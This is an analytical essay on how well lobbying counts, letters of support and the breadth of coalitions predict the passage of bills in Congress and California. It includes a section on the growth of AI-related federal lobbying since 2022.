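In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a conclusion that looks very different. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to national policy between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile. They also recorded the positions of a fixed list of powerful groups.

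*Lobbying and Legislative Representation* (Serlin and You, 2025) describes an analysis of policy outcomes that used a list of 28 business interests such as the Chamber of Commerce, 11 mass-membership groups such as the National Rifle Association, and 3 others. Business groups and affluent people both had substantial influence on outcomes, while average citizens had almost none once the model accounted for the other two. Under the model, a change had about a 16% chance of adoption when the groups strongly opposed it and about a 47% chance when they strongly favoured it.

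The best-known reply, *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017), found that majorities of the rich and of the middle class agreed on about 90% of the same questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. So much agreement makes it hard for a statistical model to separate the two groups' influence. But this reply doesn't affect the result for interest groups.

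That result can also be reconciled with Baumgartner's, because Gilens and Page measured which side powerful groups took, while Baumgartner's team measured how much each side had to spend. Going from 16% to 47% multiplies the odds by nearly five, while a large resource advantage roughly doubles them. The comparison is rough, since one range runs between two extremes and the other between two percentiles, but it suggests that a forecaster learns more from the positions of a few dozen major organisations than from their budgets. Both studies also found that change is hard. Even proposals with strong support from powerful groups failed slightly more often than they passed.

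On the environment, health care, immigration and trade, Serlin and You compared the politics of the groups lobbying each member of Congress with the views of voters in that member's district. They inferred contacts from lobbyists' campaign contributions to members, because lobbyists don't report whom they meet. Members with more conservative districts tended to hear from more conservative groups, but the link was modest. When voters' views shifted right by one standard deviation, the groups lobbying their member were about 0.1 standard deviations more conservative.

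They then estimated how much lobbying changes votes in Congress. The effects were small and, on average, moved members slightly closer to their districts' opinions. Members tended to be more effective legislators on issues that attracted more lobbying, which again suggests that lobbying affects what gets done more than how members vote. The finding about districts means that a lobbying record partly repeats what public opinion and the legislature's membership already show, so a forecaster who has accounted for who sits on the committee should give the record less weight.

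### AI lobbying since 2022

The number of federal lobbyists working on AI barely changed between 2020 and 2022, and then almost tripled. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, searched five years of filings for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and data centres.

| Year | Lobbyists reporting AI work | Share of all federal lobbyists | Clients |
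|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% | 315 |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% | 283 |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 304 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 594 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 821 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 1,024 |

The register has no issue code for AI, so AI lobbying has to be counted by searching the free text, and the count depends on the search terms. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, counted 774 client organisations for 2025 in *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major Area of Focus*, about a quarter fewer than Public Citizen. Part of the difference may come from whether data centres and autonomous vehicles are included. A word search also misses lobbyists who wrote "energy infrastructure" and meant data centres, and it counts a lobbyist who spent an afternoon on AI the same as one who worked on nothing else.

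Estimates of spending have similar problems. Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. This total leaves out what companies spend on their own lobbyists. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft paid outside firms more than $772,000 for work on AI issues but spent nearly $2.4 million on lobbying overall, according to *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026). The estimates also overstate AI work, because firms don't have to split their income by issue. When a report covers AI and taxes, for example, the whole sum counts as AI-related.

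Oprysko reports more than $53 million for all firms in the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That total isn't comparable with the $37.2 million for the previous quarter, though both come from Bloomberg Government's analysis. Growth of 36% to $53 million implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million reported as a record at the end of that year, so the two totals can't belong to the same series. Only the 36% is a like-for-like comparison, not the apparent jump of over 40% in three months.

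The latest filings cover July to September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in that quarter, up 23% from the previous quarter and 61% from a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it this year. Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September, the most of any Big Tech company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

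### What a total can forecast

Tanglis and O'Grady argue that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but the timing doesn't settle this. Congress didn't regulate AI between 2020 and 2022 either, when about 1,300 lobbyists worked on the subject instead of 3,570. Most bills fail whoever lobbies on them, so a forecaster would expect federal inaction with or without the surge. Testing the claim would require comparing bills that faced different amounts of opposition. The national total of lobbyists is the same for every AI bill pending on a given day, so it can't provide that test or help rank the bills.

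Corporations and their trade groups account for 82% of the pairings of lobbyist and client that Public Citizen found, but they don't all lobby for the same side. The Recording Industry Association of America, a corporate trade group, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 while seeking copyright protection against AI companies, which Bloomberg Government puts on a par with Nvidia's spending. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did. AI companies also disagree with each other. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group backing candidates who favour AI safety rules, while a rival political committee funded from the same industry planned to spend $125 million on candidates who want lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*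 (2026). The lobbying totals exclude this campaign money.

Some of the lobbying isn't about legislation. More than 100 organisations hired AI lobbyists for the first time in early 2026, and many were trying to sell to the government or to keep up with events. Coretsu, a startup that makes AI tools for government, spent $610,000 on five lobbying firms in one quarter, more than any other client except Microsoft.

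Suppose ten lobbyists report working on a bill. By McKay's ratio, two opponents offset seven supporters, so eight in favour and two against would lean slightly towards passage, while seven in favour and three against would lean towards failure. Supporters would need about 78% of the lobbyists on a bill to break even. The register would show ten lobbyists in both cases. The calculation treats all lobbyists as equal and applies an average to a single bill, but the same problem would arise with any ratio well above one.

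A forecaster can recover some of the missing positions. Serlin and You used interest groups' public positions on congressional bills to place the groups politically, and the same can be done for a single bill by matching clients in the register to their letters, testimony and press releases. A client's commercial interest sometimes indicates its side. One of Nvidia's lobbying firms disclosed only work "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry", but Nvidia sells chips to China, so it presumably opposed a provision to restrict those sales. Lawmakers dropped such a provision from the fiscal 2026 defence bill (Bloomberg Government, *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*, 2025). Nvidia was defending the status quo, which is the easier side to be on. The lobbying may have made the difference, or the provision may have been likely to be dropped anyway.

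Even when the sides are known, lobbying resources should change a forecast only moderately. In the federal study, a large resource advantage raised the chance of success for a business side that wanted change from 52% to 66%, an odds ratio of about 1.8. For a bill with a 10% chance of passing, that ratio gives 17% if the bill's supporters have the advantage and 6% if its opponents do. Clear opposition from the administration would cut the chance to about 2%. These numbers are rough because they come from partial wins on issues from twenty-five years ago. If the forecaster knows that lobbying on the bill is heavy but not who is paying for which side, the estimate should stay close to 10%.

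## Do letters of support and the number of signatories predict passage?

Bills with more organisations on record in support pass more often, but large studies of California and of Congress both estimate that each extra organisation adds only roughly 1% to 3% to the odds. Letters have one advantage over the lobbying register, which is that the writer has to take a side.

### How letters become data

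California's staff analyses, with their lists of letter-writers, are online, so researchers can count supporters and opponents on thousands of bills.

The letters themselves are harder to get. The nonprofit newsroom CalMatters (2026) reported in March that organisations file them through a portal that legislators and their staff can read but the public can't, although the letters are legally public records. The public has to ask staff for them bill by bill. When CalMatters requested every letter the Assembly had received from 1 January to 10 February, the Assembly took until May to hand them over. By then many of the bills had died, moved to the other chamber or changed heavily, according to a second story from CalMatters (2026). Two bills to put the letters online never got a hearing. At least ten state legislatures, including those of Hawaii and West Virginia, do post them, but in California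 a forecaster has to rely on the staff lists.

Committees count letters differently. The Senate Labor and Public Employment Committee's *Letter Policy* treats "oppose unless amended" as opposition and doesn't accept "support if amended". According to the California Senate's *Letters of Support and Opposition*, the Senate Human Services Committee lists neither, and the Environmental Quality Committee also leaves out conditional positions. This matters for AI bills because companies often ask for changes instead of opposing a bill outright.

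Joint letters cause a bigger discrepancy. The Labor committee lists every organisation on a joint letter, as long as each supplies a logo or signature and the sender selects each one in the portal. The Human Services committee warns that it may record a joint letter as a single letter. A letter from thirty organisations could therefore count as thirty supporters in the Labor committee and one in Human Services.

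A count can also fall when nobody has changed their mind. If a bill's author doesn't send the Human Services committee updated letters before the floor vote, the floor analysis will list no supporters or opponents. The Senate Appropriations Committee's fiscal analyses never list them. A drop to zero in either analysis is not evidence that support or opposition has changed, so a forecaster should use the last full list and note its date.

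Former state senator Jerry Hill told CalMatters that some committee consultants slanted the positions in their analyses. Cohen and colleagues tested whether this affected their results by adding a term to their model for each of the 61 staff members who wrote the analyses, and the results held. That check would account for a staff member who always listed too few supporters, but not one who did so only on certain bills.

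### What one more supporter is worth

Nhat-Dang Do has built a very large dataset from these lists. Do's dissertation, *Achieving Representation Through Racial Minority Interest Groups (RMIG) in the United States* (2022), was about lobbying by organisations that represent racial minorities. A follow-up study in 2026 used more than 250,000 staff analyses, covering 33,176 bills from 1997 to 2018. Do counted the supporters and opponents of each bill, sorted them into 14 types and estimated this model:

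Log odds of passage = constant + b₁ × net support + b₂ × diversity + b₃ × (1 if the bill has any supporter) + controls

Net support and diversity are defined as before. The third term distinguishes bills with no supporters from bills whose supporters are all of one type, since both have a diversity of zero. The controls include the year, the topic, and facts about the bill's author, such as party and whether the author led the party or chaired an important committee.

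Passage here means passing both chambers, so a bill that the governor later vetoed counts as a success. The difference between passage and enactment matters for AI bills because Governor Newsom has vetoed some of them.

Each net supporter above the average raised the odds of passage by 1% to 3%. Ten more net supporters would raise a 50% chance of passage to between 52% and 57%. A full unit of diversity raised the odds by about 20% to 25%, though real gaps are smaller. Bills with a racial minority organisation among their supporters had an average diversity of 0.60, even with those organisations excluded, compared with 0.39 for other bills. A gap of that size would raise the odds by 4% or 5%, about as much as two more supporters.

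Size and diversity also had a negative interaction, so each added less when the other was already high. A forecaster who multiplies the two gains for a long and varied list of supporters will overestimate the bill's chances of passing.

Do estimated the effect of diversity at different coalition sizes. For bills without a racial minority organisation in support, the effect was close to zero at every size, and the confidence interval included zero. Diversity clearly helped only small coalitions that included such an organisation. These organisations supported 3% to 4% of bills in the late 1990s and almost 10% by the mid-2010s, so for at least nine bills in ten, the best estimate is that diversity made almost no difference.

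The result changed again when Do looked only at the quarter of bills whose supporters had most often been on the same side before. Among these bills, the diversity of the coalition predicted passage, but its size mostly didn't. Do illustrates this with two bills on police use of force that police unions fought hard. AB 392 passed with more than 200 supporters of eight types, and SB 731 failed with 66 supporters of six types. One civil rights group, Asian Americans Advancing Justice, supported both. It had previously sided 27 times with a union that backed AB 392 and 13 times with a union that backed SB 731. This is weak evidence, because the first union may just write more letters.

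Do's data also seem to leave out many bills that died early. They cover about 1,500 bills a year, while Cohen and colleagues counted 44,109 introduced from 2001 to 2020, or about 2,200 a year. The most likely explanation is that staff don't write an analysis for a bill that never gets a hearing. If so, Do's estimates apply to bills that got a hearing, and someone forecasting a newly introduced bill first has to estimate its chance of getting one.

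### Letters and lobbying on climate bills

The study by Cohen and colleagues is narrower, since it covers only climate-related Assembly bills and stops at committee passage. But it is the one that measured letters and lobbying on the same bills. Written out, its index of breadth and volume is:

Index = ln(1 + effective number of types) × √(1 + letters from groups that aren't major lobbyists)

The researchers defined a major lobbyist as a group that had lobbied on at least the median number of bills in the previous session.

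With everything else at its average, increasing the index from 0 (the 5th percentile) to 7 (the 95th) raised a bill's predicted chance of getting through committee from about 52% to 84%, nearly a fivefold increase in the odds. The model controls for lobbying, the sponsor's party and committee posts, how early in the year the sponsor introduced the bill, and recent drought and extreme weather.

The table illustrates the index by applying the study's coefficient, 0.227 per point, to made-up lists of letters, none of them from major lobbyists.

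| Letters of support | Index | Chance of clearing committee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 58% |
| 10, all from one type | 2.3 | 65% |
| 10, split 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.2 | 74% |
| 15, from five types equally | 7.2 | 85% |
| 100, all from one type | 7.0 | 84% |

Fifteen letters from five types score about the same as a hundred from one type. Two real bills show the same trade-off, each scoring 7.0. A bill to fund energy efficiency in low-income homes had 51 letters but an effective number of types of only 1.6, while a bill exempting small poultry farms from inspections had 23 letters and 3.2 effective types. The formula builds in this trade-off, so the 84% can't show whether breadth or volume accounted for it.

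The researchers also tested breadth on its own, with the number of letters as a separate control. The predicted chance then rose from 40% at the 5th percentile of breadth to over 99% at the 95th. Few bills are that likely to get through committee, so I read the 99% figure as a sign that the estimate depends heavily on how the model is set up.

Hearings may explain part of the difference in passage rates between bills with and without letters. Staff list letters in the analysis they write for a hearing, so some of the 28% of bills without letters may never have had a hearing. Those bills would be counted as having no letters and would fail in committee whether or not anyone supported them.

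The index's effect disappeared once ten or more major lobbyists wrote in support of a bill. When none did, the predicted chance of passage rose from 42% to 86% over the same range. More than half of the bills with any letters had at most one from a major lobbyist, so the exception covers a minority of bills, but a prominent AI bill backed by unions and large national groups could be one of them. For such a bill, letters from many small supporters add little information.

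Lobbying, by contrast, went with lower odds of clearing committee. Each extra lobbying entry on a bill multiplied those odds by about 0.89, so 14 entries would cancel the gain from raising the index from 0 to 7. The average bill had 17 entries while in committee. The researchers' counting method probably exaggerates this effect. For bills that cleared committee, they counted only the reports that lobbyists had certainly filed before then, but for bills that failed, they counted every report on the bill. Lobbyists report each quarter, so a bill that sat in committee for a whole session had longer to collect entries.

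A bill can fail even with a very long list of supporters. AB 958, a 2019–2020 bill for a pilot programme to put organic food in schools, had 138 letters of support and died in committee. AB 2006, a 2004 bill on electricity supply, passed with one supporter. Dropping any single bill, including either of these, barely changed the average result, but a prediction for one bill based on that average could still be far wrong.

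### Endorsements in Congress

Congress has no equivalent of the California lists, but House members send each other "Dear Colleague" letters asking for support, and some name organisations that endorse the bill. *Cue-Taking in Congress* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig, 2019) matches 93,967 of these letters, sent from 1999 to 2010, to 6,633 bills. Only 27% of the bills had a letter that named an interest group.

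A bill with no endorsing groups had a 9% chance of passing the House. The chance was 10% with 10 groups and 20% with 75. Each additional group corresponds to about 1.3% higher odds, which is within the range Do found in California. The sponsor's position matters far more. By the model's coefficients, having a sponsor in the majority party corresponds to the same increase in the odds as about 104 endorsing groups, and having a sponsor on the committee that receives the bill corresponds to the same increase as about 69.

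The number of groups predicted whether a bill passed on the floor but not whether a committee approved it. That fits the political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz's finding that coalition size has little to do with which bills congressional committees consider. Letters did predict committee success in the California climate study, perhaps because its index also measures breadth.

Who endorses a bill affects how many cosponsors it attracts. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues measured how well connected each group was by looking at which groups had signed Supreme Court briefs together. One endorsement from a moderately well-connected group, such as the Anti-Defamation League, raised the expected number of cosponsors from 33 to 38, as much as endorsements from 19 less-connected groups would. An endorsement from one of the best-connected groups, such as Planned Parenthood, raised it from 33 to 51, as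 much as 61 less-connected groups would. These endorsements affected passage only through the extra cosponsors, and 18 more cosponsors would raise a 9% chance of passage to just under 10%.

The sample contains only bills with a letter urging support, so these estimates describe bills that a sponsor was promoting. The researchers also removed the 2% of letters that opposed a bill. A bill with 75 endorsers and no opponents therefore looks the same in their data as one with 75 endorsers and 75 opponents.

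### What a count measures

A long list of signatories partly reflects effort, though often not the signatories' own. In California, an organisation can join a joint letter just by supplying its logo. In Congress, much of the work falls on the sponsor's staff, who contact groups before introducing the bill, send them the text, wait for their review and make the changes they ask for. A sponsor willing to do this is probably also pushing the bill hard in other ways, so the number of signatories partly reflects that wider effort.

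The number of letters also reflects how well supporters are organised. The 51 letters on the energy efficiency bill came almost entirely from one or two kinds of group, as you would expect if a network had asked its members to write. Cohen and colleagues couldn't see which groups had coordinated but presumed that many had. If twenty local chapters of one association write, a forecaster should probably count them as closer to one supporter than to twenty.

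Important bills draw letters from both sides, so a high count of supporters may only mean that a bill is prominent. Net support corrects for this only partly, because opposition seems to count for much more than support in the lobbying studies. The side a group takes can also be informative. In Do's raw figures, about 66% of the bills that racial minority organisations supported passed both chambers, compared with about 41% of those they opposed. The odds of passage differ by a factor of nearly three, the same difference that 35 to 100 extra net supporters would make at Do's rates. The comparison has no controls, and some of the difference may come from groups choosing to support bills that were already likely to pass.

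None of these studies counted signatures from individuals. Cohen and colleagues excluded individuals because so few of them write to committees. The nearest evidence is *Policy Influence*, a study of campaigns that gather public comments in bulk on proposed federal agency rules. It found little evidence that these campaigns directly make lobbying more successful. Coalitions did better when they got more members of Congress involved, but members sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, while public interest groups ran most of the mass campaigns. An open letter with tens of thousands of names is more like those campaigns than like a committee's list of supporters, so the 1% to 3% per organisation doesn't apply to its signatures.

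## Does a broad coalition do better than a large one?

Congressional committees are more likely to take up a bill when many different kinds of organisation support it, but extra supporters of the same kind don't seem to help. The gain from breadth is modest and may apply only to some bills. Evidence from Europe suggests that on issues few lobbyists care about, a varied coalition does worse than a uniform one.

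### Why breadth might inform legislators

Committee chairs have far more bills than time. Lorenz (2017), in *Prioritized Interests*, argues that they choose among bills roughly like this:

Expected value of taking up a bill = value of the bill to the chair × chance that it passes if the committee takes it up

Suppose a chair values one bill at 10 and gives it a 10% chance of passing, and values another at 4 and gives it a 50% chance. The expected values are 1 and 2, so the chair should take up the second bill. But the chair has to guess these chances before most members have taken a position.

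A bill's list of supporters helps predict whether it will advance. The bill still has several stages to clear, so it needs support from many kinds of legislator, and most organisations can sway only the members whose voters they represent. In Lorenz's example, three drug companies back one health bill, and a doctors' association, an insurer and a consumer group back another. Both bills have three supporters, but the second group can appeal to more members.

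*Strange Bedfellows* (Phinney 2017) develops much of this theory from the US welfare reform of 1996. Groups representing poor people had little money, so they worked with very different partners to pool resources and pass information to legislators. Such alliances are a more believable signal because they are hard to hold together. The evidence comes from a single law and concerns which proposals got into it, not whether it passed. It is most relevant to a group trying to add an AI provision to a bill that will pass anyway.

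### What broad coalitions cost

Partners with different aims have to spend time reaching agreement, and they risk their reputations with their own members. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, calls these cooperation costs and argues that they can give partners less reason to contribute. But Heaney and Leifeld, in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, argue that groups may give more to a coalition that spans the parties if they think this makes it more likely to win.

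Compromise can also weaken a coalition's demands. If a union and a software trade association both back a bill on AI audits, they may have agreed only on voluntary audits. The alliance could raise the bill's chance of passing while lowering the union's chance of getting the mandatory audits it wanted.

*Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk, 2024) gives another reason for caution. It presents a mathematical model in which two groups can each pay for research into whether a policy would work. A policymaker who cares only about quality compares the groups' proposal with an alternative, such as the status quo. The groups can withhold unfavourable results, and the policymaker can't tell whether a missing result was unfavourable or never existed.

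Dodyk illustrates the model with a policy that has a 25% chance of being good. One favourable result raises this to 60%, and by Bayes' rule two raise it to 87%. If a coalition presents only one favourable result, the policymaker has to consider that it may be hiding a second, bad result, so the chance is only 51%.

If the alternative has a 40% chance of being good, 51% is enough to win, and groups whose interests differ moderately can gain by joining forces and hiding bad news. If the alternative has a 70% chance, the groups need two favourable results, so they have to pool what they know. Dodyk has no data on how often either case occurs. Diversity can also be linked to success in the model, so finding that broad coalitions win more often wouldn't show that they gave legislators better information.

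### Breadth and size in Congress

Lorenz tested the signalling theory on 4,757 House and Senate bills from 2005 to 2014, using data from MapLight, a nonprofit that recorded which organisations publicly supported or opposed bills. The outcome was whether a committee in the bill's first chamber held a markup (a session for amending the bill) or sent the bill to the floor.

MapLight sorted organisations into 430 industries and causes. Lorenz counted how many of these types appeared on each side and subtracted the opponents' count from the supporters'. This measure is simpler than the diversity index that runs from 0 to 1, because it ignores how evenly the letters are spread across types. Ten letters split 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 count as five types, and so do ten letters split evenly among five.

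Bills one standard deviation above average in breadth of support were about nine percentage points more likely to be considered in committee than bills one standard deviation below. That is the difference between having about twelve more types of group for a bill than against it and having about six more against it than for it. The equivalent increase in net support lowered the chance of consideration by about eleven points.

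Money made little difference. Lorenz measured donations in units of $2.675 million, enough for one political action committee to give the legal maximum to all 535 members of Congress. Each extra unit was associated with 0.7% higher odds, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

Adding one organisation changes several variables in the model at once, including net support, the total number of groups and how evenly matched the sides are. The table adds up Lorenz's coefficients for a bill that already has more supporters than opponents, with donations held fixed.

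| Change to the bill | Odds of committee consideration |
|---|---|
| One more supporter, of a type already in support | 1.2% lower |
| One more supporter, of a new type | 2.1% higher |
| One more opponent, of a type already opposed | 5.8% higher |
| One more opponent, of a new type | 2.3% higher |
| Sponsor in the majority party and on the committee, instead of neither | about 12 times higher |

The rows for opponents look wrong, since opposition predicts failure in most other studies. The most likely explanation is that organisations often wait to oppose a bill until it starts to advance, so their opposition is partly a sign of the bill's progress. The same problem makes it unwise to conclude that extra supporters hurt a bill's chances. The journal version of the study, published in 2020, reports little association between a coalition's size and its success.

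The last row shows that it would take about 120 new supporters, each of a different type, to match the advantage of having a majority-party sponsor on the committee.

Breadth also helped only some bills. Each additional net type was associated with about 4% higher odds for majority-party bills, but with no measurable change for minority-party bills. Breadth helped under divided government, but not measurably when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Lorenz's explanation is that chairs need the signal most when a bill's prospects are uncertain. Minority-party bills rarely advance, no matter who supports them, and divided government makes even majority-party bills harder to pass.

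Republicans have held the House, the Senate and the presidency since January 2025, so federal AI bills in this Congress fall under unified government, where broader coalitions showed no measurable gain. That result is uncertain because it rests on 789 bills, and its margin of error includes the gain found under divided government.

In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz compares two Republican priorities from 2017. More organisations opposed the tax cut than supported it, but its supporters represented a wider range of interests, and it became law. On the bill to repeal and replace the Affordable Care Act, opponents represented the wider range of interests, and the bill failed. This is weak evidence because there are only two cases, their outcomes were already known, and both come from a period of unified government, when the statistical model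 shows no clear effect.

### What the MapLight data leave out

MapLight researched bills that moved forward or got into the news, about 9% of all bills introduced. Committees sent about 21% of the researched bills to the floor, compared with 7% of all bills. Lorenz expects this selection to make the effects look smaller than they are.

Timing is a more serious problem for forecasters. Lorenz, Furnas and Crosson (2020), in *Large-N bill positions data from MapLight.org*, found that even in the best-covered Congress, MapLight had positions for only a quarter of the bills that died in committee, but for most bills that got further. MapLight also kept only each organisation's latest position, which may date from after the committee acted. A forecaster working before the markup would have seen a shorter list of positions, and perhaps a less varied one.

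MapLight's *Bill Positions* covers 2007 to 2021, before most AI bills were introduced. To apply the finding now, a forecaster has to identify a bill's supporters from press releases, testimony and letters, then sort them by type.

Suppose two AI bills have the same number of supporters and opponents, but one has ten more net types behind it. By Lorenz's average estimate, that bill's odds of getting out of committee are about 1.4 times as high. If the other bill has a 7% chance, the broader one has about 9.5%.

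### When few lobbyists are watching

Junk studied 122 coalitions on 50 policy issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Diverse coalitions were more successful at getting the policies they wanted on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, while uniform coalitions were more successful on issues that attracted little.

Junk gives two reasons why attention could reverse the effect. When many organisations are active on an issue, policymakers worry more about a backlash against a decision with narrow support, so they value signs of agreement between groups as different as businesses and charities. Members of a diverse coalition also have more reason to settle their differences when they face strong competition. When an issue gets little attention, policymakers need less reassurance, but the coalition's members still have to work to cooperate.

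American evidence loosely fits this pattern. Mixed sides also did worse in the study of 98 Washington issues, most of which never made the television news. But that study compared whole sides, while Junk studied coalitions that worked together, and television coverage isn't the same as attention from lobbyists.

AI is in the news every day, but many AI bills attract little lobbying. Most unions, hospitals and film studios have no reason to get involved in a proposal for a Pentagon steering committee, for example. On a bill like that, a few defence groups that agree on exactly what they want may do better than a varied alliance that has to negotiate. By contrast, a bill to make employers answer for automated firing decisions directly affects unions, employers and software companies. If some employers joined the unions in support, legislators would learn that some of the businesses the bill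 would regulate accept it, which they couldn't learn from the unions' support alone.

To judge salience in Junk's sense, a forecaster should therefore count the organisations active on the particular bill, including its opponents, rather than news stories about AI. The count can change during a session, because a narrow bill may become contested as it nears a floor vote. A small, uniform coalition that had the advantage in March may need allies by August. A sample of 122 coalitions is too small to show how many organisations make an issue salient, and results from parliamentary systems may not carry over to American legislatures.

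### Coalitions in agency rulemaking

Some of the most favourable evidence on diverse coalitions comes from US agency rulemaking rather than legislation. After a law passes, federal agencies often write the detailed rules. An agency publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone, and has to respond to them when it issues the final rule.

Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied comments that organisations signed jointly on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Dwidar measured influence by how closely a comment's wording matched the final rule, after removing headings, footnotes and common words and controlling for other factors. Agencies often copy suggested language, so a close match is reasonable evidence that they used the comment, though groups could also have suggested something the agency already planned to do.

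Organisationally diverse coalitions had more influence, but bipartisan ones did not. Dwidar gives an example of each in the Niskanen Center podcast *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019). A business such as Sony working with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is organisationally diverse. The ACLU working with the National Rifle Association is bipartisan, since one leans Democratic and the other Republican, but not organisationally diverse, since both are advocacy groups.

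This finding is a useful warning about AI campaigns that advertise supporters from the left and the right, because they may still have only one type of organisation behind them. But it may not hold in Congress, since most Senate bills need some votes from the minority party, whereas agency officials don't need votes from both parties to issue a rule.

Other research on rulemaking puts more weight on agreement. Nelson and Yackee (2012), as Dodyk summarises their work, found that coalitions had influence when they showed consensus and included members who could supply technical information. Haeder and Yackee similarly expect lobbying of the White House office that reviews draft rules to work best when groups agree. A broad coalition could have the advantages of both breadth and agreement if its members agree on a text, but agreement on a slogan alone would be of little use to officials who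 need precise wording.

Dwidar (2021), in *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, also finds that joining a coalition didn't by itself make advocacy for disadvantaged people more influential, but that the coalition's characteristics, including its organisational diversity, did matter. For AI, these findings apply mainly after a law has passed, when an agency decides what counts as a sufficient audit or a reportable incident. They are much less informative about whether Congress will require audits.

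### Stage, venue and measure

Researchers who find different effects of breadth often studied different things. Pritoni and colleagues note that a coalition's success seems to depend on its size and mix of members, the salience of the issue and the arena where it lobbies.

| Study | Outcome measured | Relationship with breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | Committee consideration in Congress | Positive, mainly for majority-party bills and under divided government |
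| Cohen and colleagues | Committee passage in California | Positive |
| Do | Passage by both chambers in California | Close to zero for most bills |
| Hojnacki and colleagues | Full or partial success within four years in Washington | Negative for sides mixing business and citizen groups |
| Junk | Getting preferred policies in five European countries | Positive on salient issues, negative on others |
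| Dwidar | Similarity between comments and final agency rules | Positive for types of organisation, none for bipartisanship |

The two American studies that stop at the committee stage both find a gain from breadth, as the signalling theory predicts for that stage. In that theory, committee chairs use breadth to guess which bills can pass. If they guess well, the bills that get through committee already have enough support, so breadth predicts less about what happens to them afterwards. This could explain why Do found almost no effect of breadth on passage by both chambers, but other differences between the studies could explain it too. Do's data has only 14 types of organisation, compared with 430 in Lorenz's, so two coalitions that look alike in Do's data might look very different in Lorenz's.

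Dwidar found that coalitions have more influence over agency rules when salience is low, and Junk found that breadth helps a coalition more when salience is high. Both findings could be true, because coalitions in general might have more influence on low-salience issues, and uniform coalitions might do best there.

The results on size can also be partly reconciled. In California, more net support slightly raised the odds of passage. Lorenz found no such benefit, but that model also included the total number of groups active on a bill, and each extra group went with about 2% higher odds. Part of the apparent benefit of more supporters in the California study therefore appears in Lorenz as a benefit of more attention.

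A forecaster can reasonably raise the estimate a little for a bill still in committee if enough organisations are active on it and its supporters are more varied than those of similar bills. Once the bill reaches the floor, the committee's approval already reflects some of that support, so raising the estimate again for the same supporters would count it twice.

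## Do coalitions make bills succeed, or join the ones that will?

Coalitions probably both help bills pass and join bills that are already likely to pass, but researchers have not been able to measure how much they do of each. In experiments that randomly choose which legislators a lobbyist contacts, lobbying late in a bill's life seems to change few positions. So part of the link between support and passage probably comes from groups backing bills that were already doing well. Forecasters can still use the link if they count only the supporters a bill has on the day of the forecast.

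Political scientists distinguish attainment from influence. A group attains its demand if the government does what it asked for. It has influence if the government would have acted differently without it. Suppose a hospital association backs ten bills and eight pass, but seven of those would have passed anyway. A patients' group backs ten bills that had no chance without its support, and two pass. The association attained far more, but the patients' group had twice the influence. Public records can show attainment, but to estimate influence, researchers have to work out what would have happened without the group.

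### Four explanations for the same law

Suppose forty organisations support a state bill that requires hospitals to tell patients when AI software has read their scans, and the bill becomes law.

The organisations may have changed the outcome. Perhaps several members of the health committee planned to vote no until nurses and patients from their districts persuaded them.

Or the forty may have joined a bill that was already likely to pass. Perhaps the chamber's leader promised a floor vote in January, and most of them signed in March to share the credit. Government officials seem to behave this way. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015), in *Partners in Advocacy*, used the study of 98 Washington issues to examine when officials become leading advocates. They argue that officials "join a bandwagon" when a side already has many lobbying resources and prominent officials behind it. The side with more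 high-level officials won 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the side with more campaign contributions from political action committees. If officials pick sides that look likely to win, the 78% partly measures how well they predict the outcome.

Interest groups also choose which alliances to join, and they see more benefit in one that already includes organisations they consider "pivotal" to success, according to *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone* (1997). Cause and effect are similarly hard to separate with campaign money. Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian note in *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives* that contributions often accompany votes in the donors' favour, but groups may be giving to members who already agree with them.

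A third possibility is that the sponsor both recruited the supporters and got the bill passed. Suppose she chairs the health committee, and her staff phoned the forty organisations before she introduced the bill. One House legislative director told Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues in a 2016 interview that industry backing was "the easiest way to get cosponsors". Researchers can control for a sponsor's party and committee posts, but not easily for how hard she works on a bill.

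Finally, the supporters may have trimmed their demands to what could pass. Perhaps the original bill let patients sue hospitals that kept quiet, the sponsor dropped that right when hospitals objected, and the hospital association then signed the letter of support. Dropping the right would have both added a supporter and made the bill easier to pass. The patients' groups would have got what they asked for in their last letter, but not what they wanted at the start. To catch this, a forecaster has to record each group's demands when it first states them.

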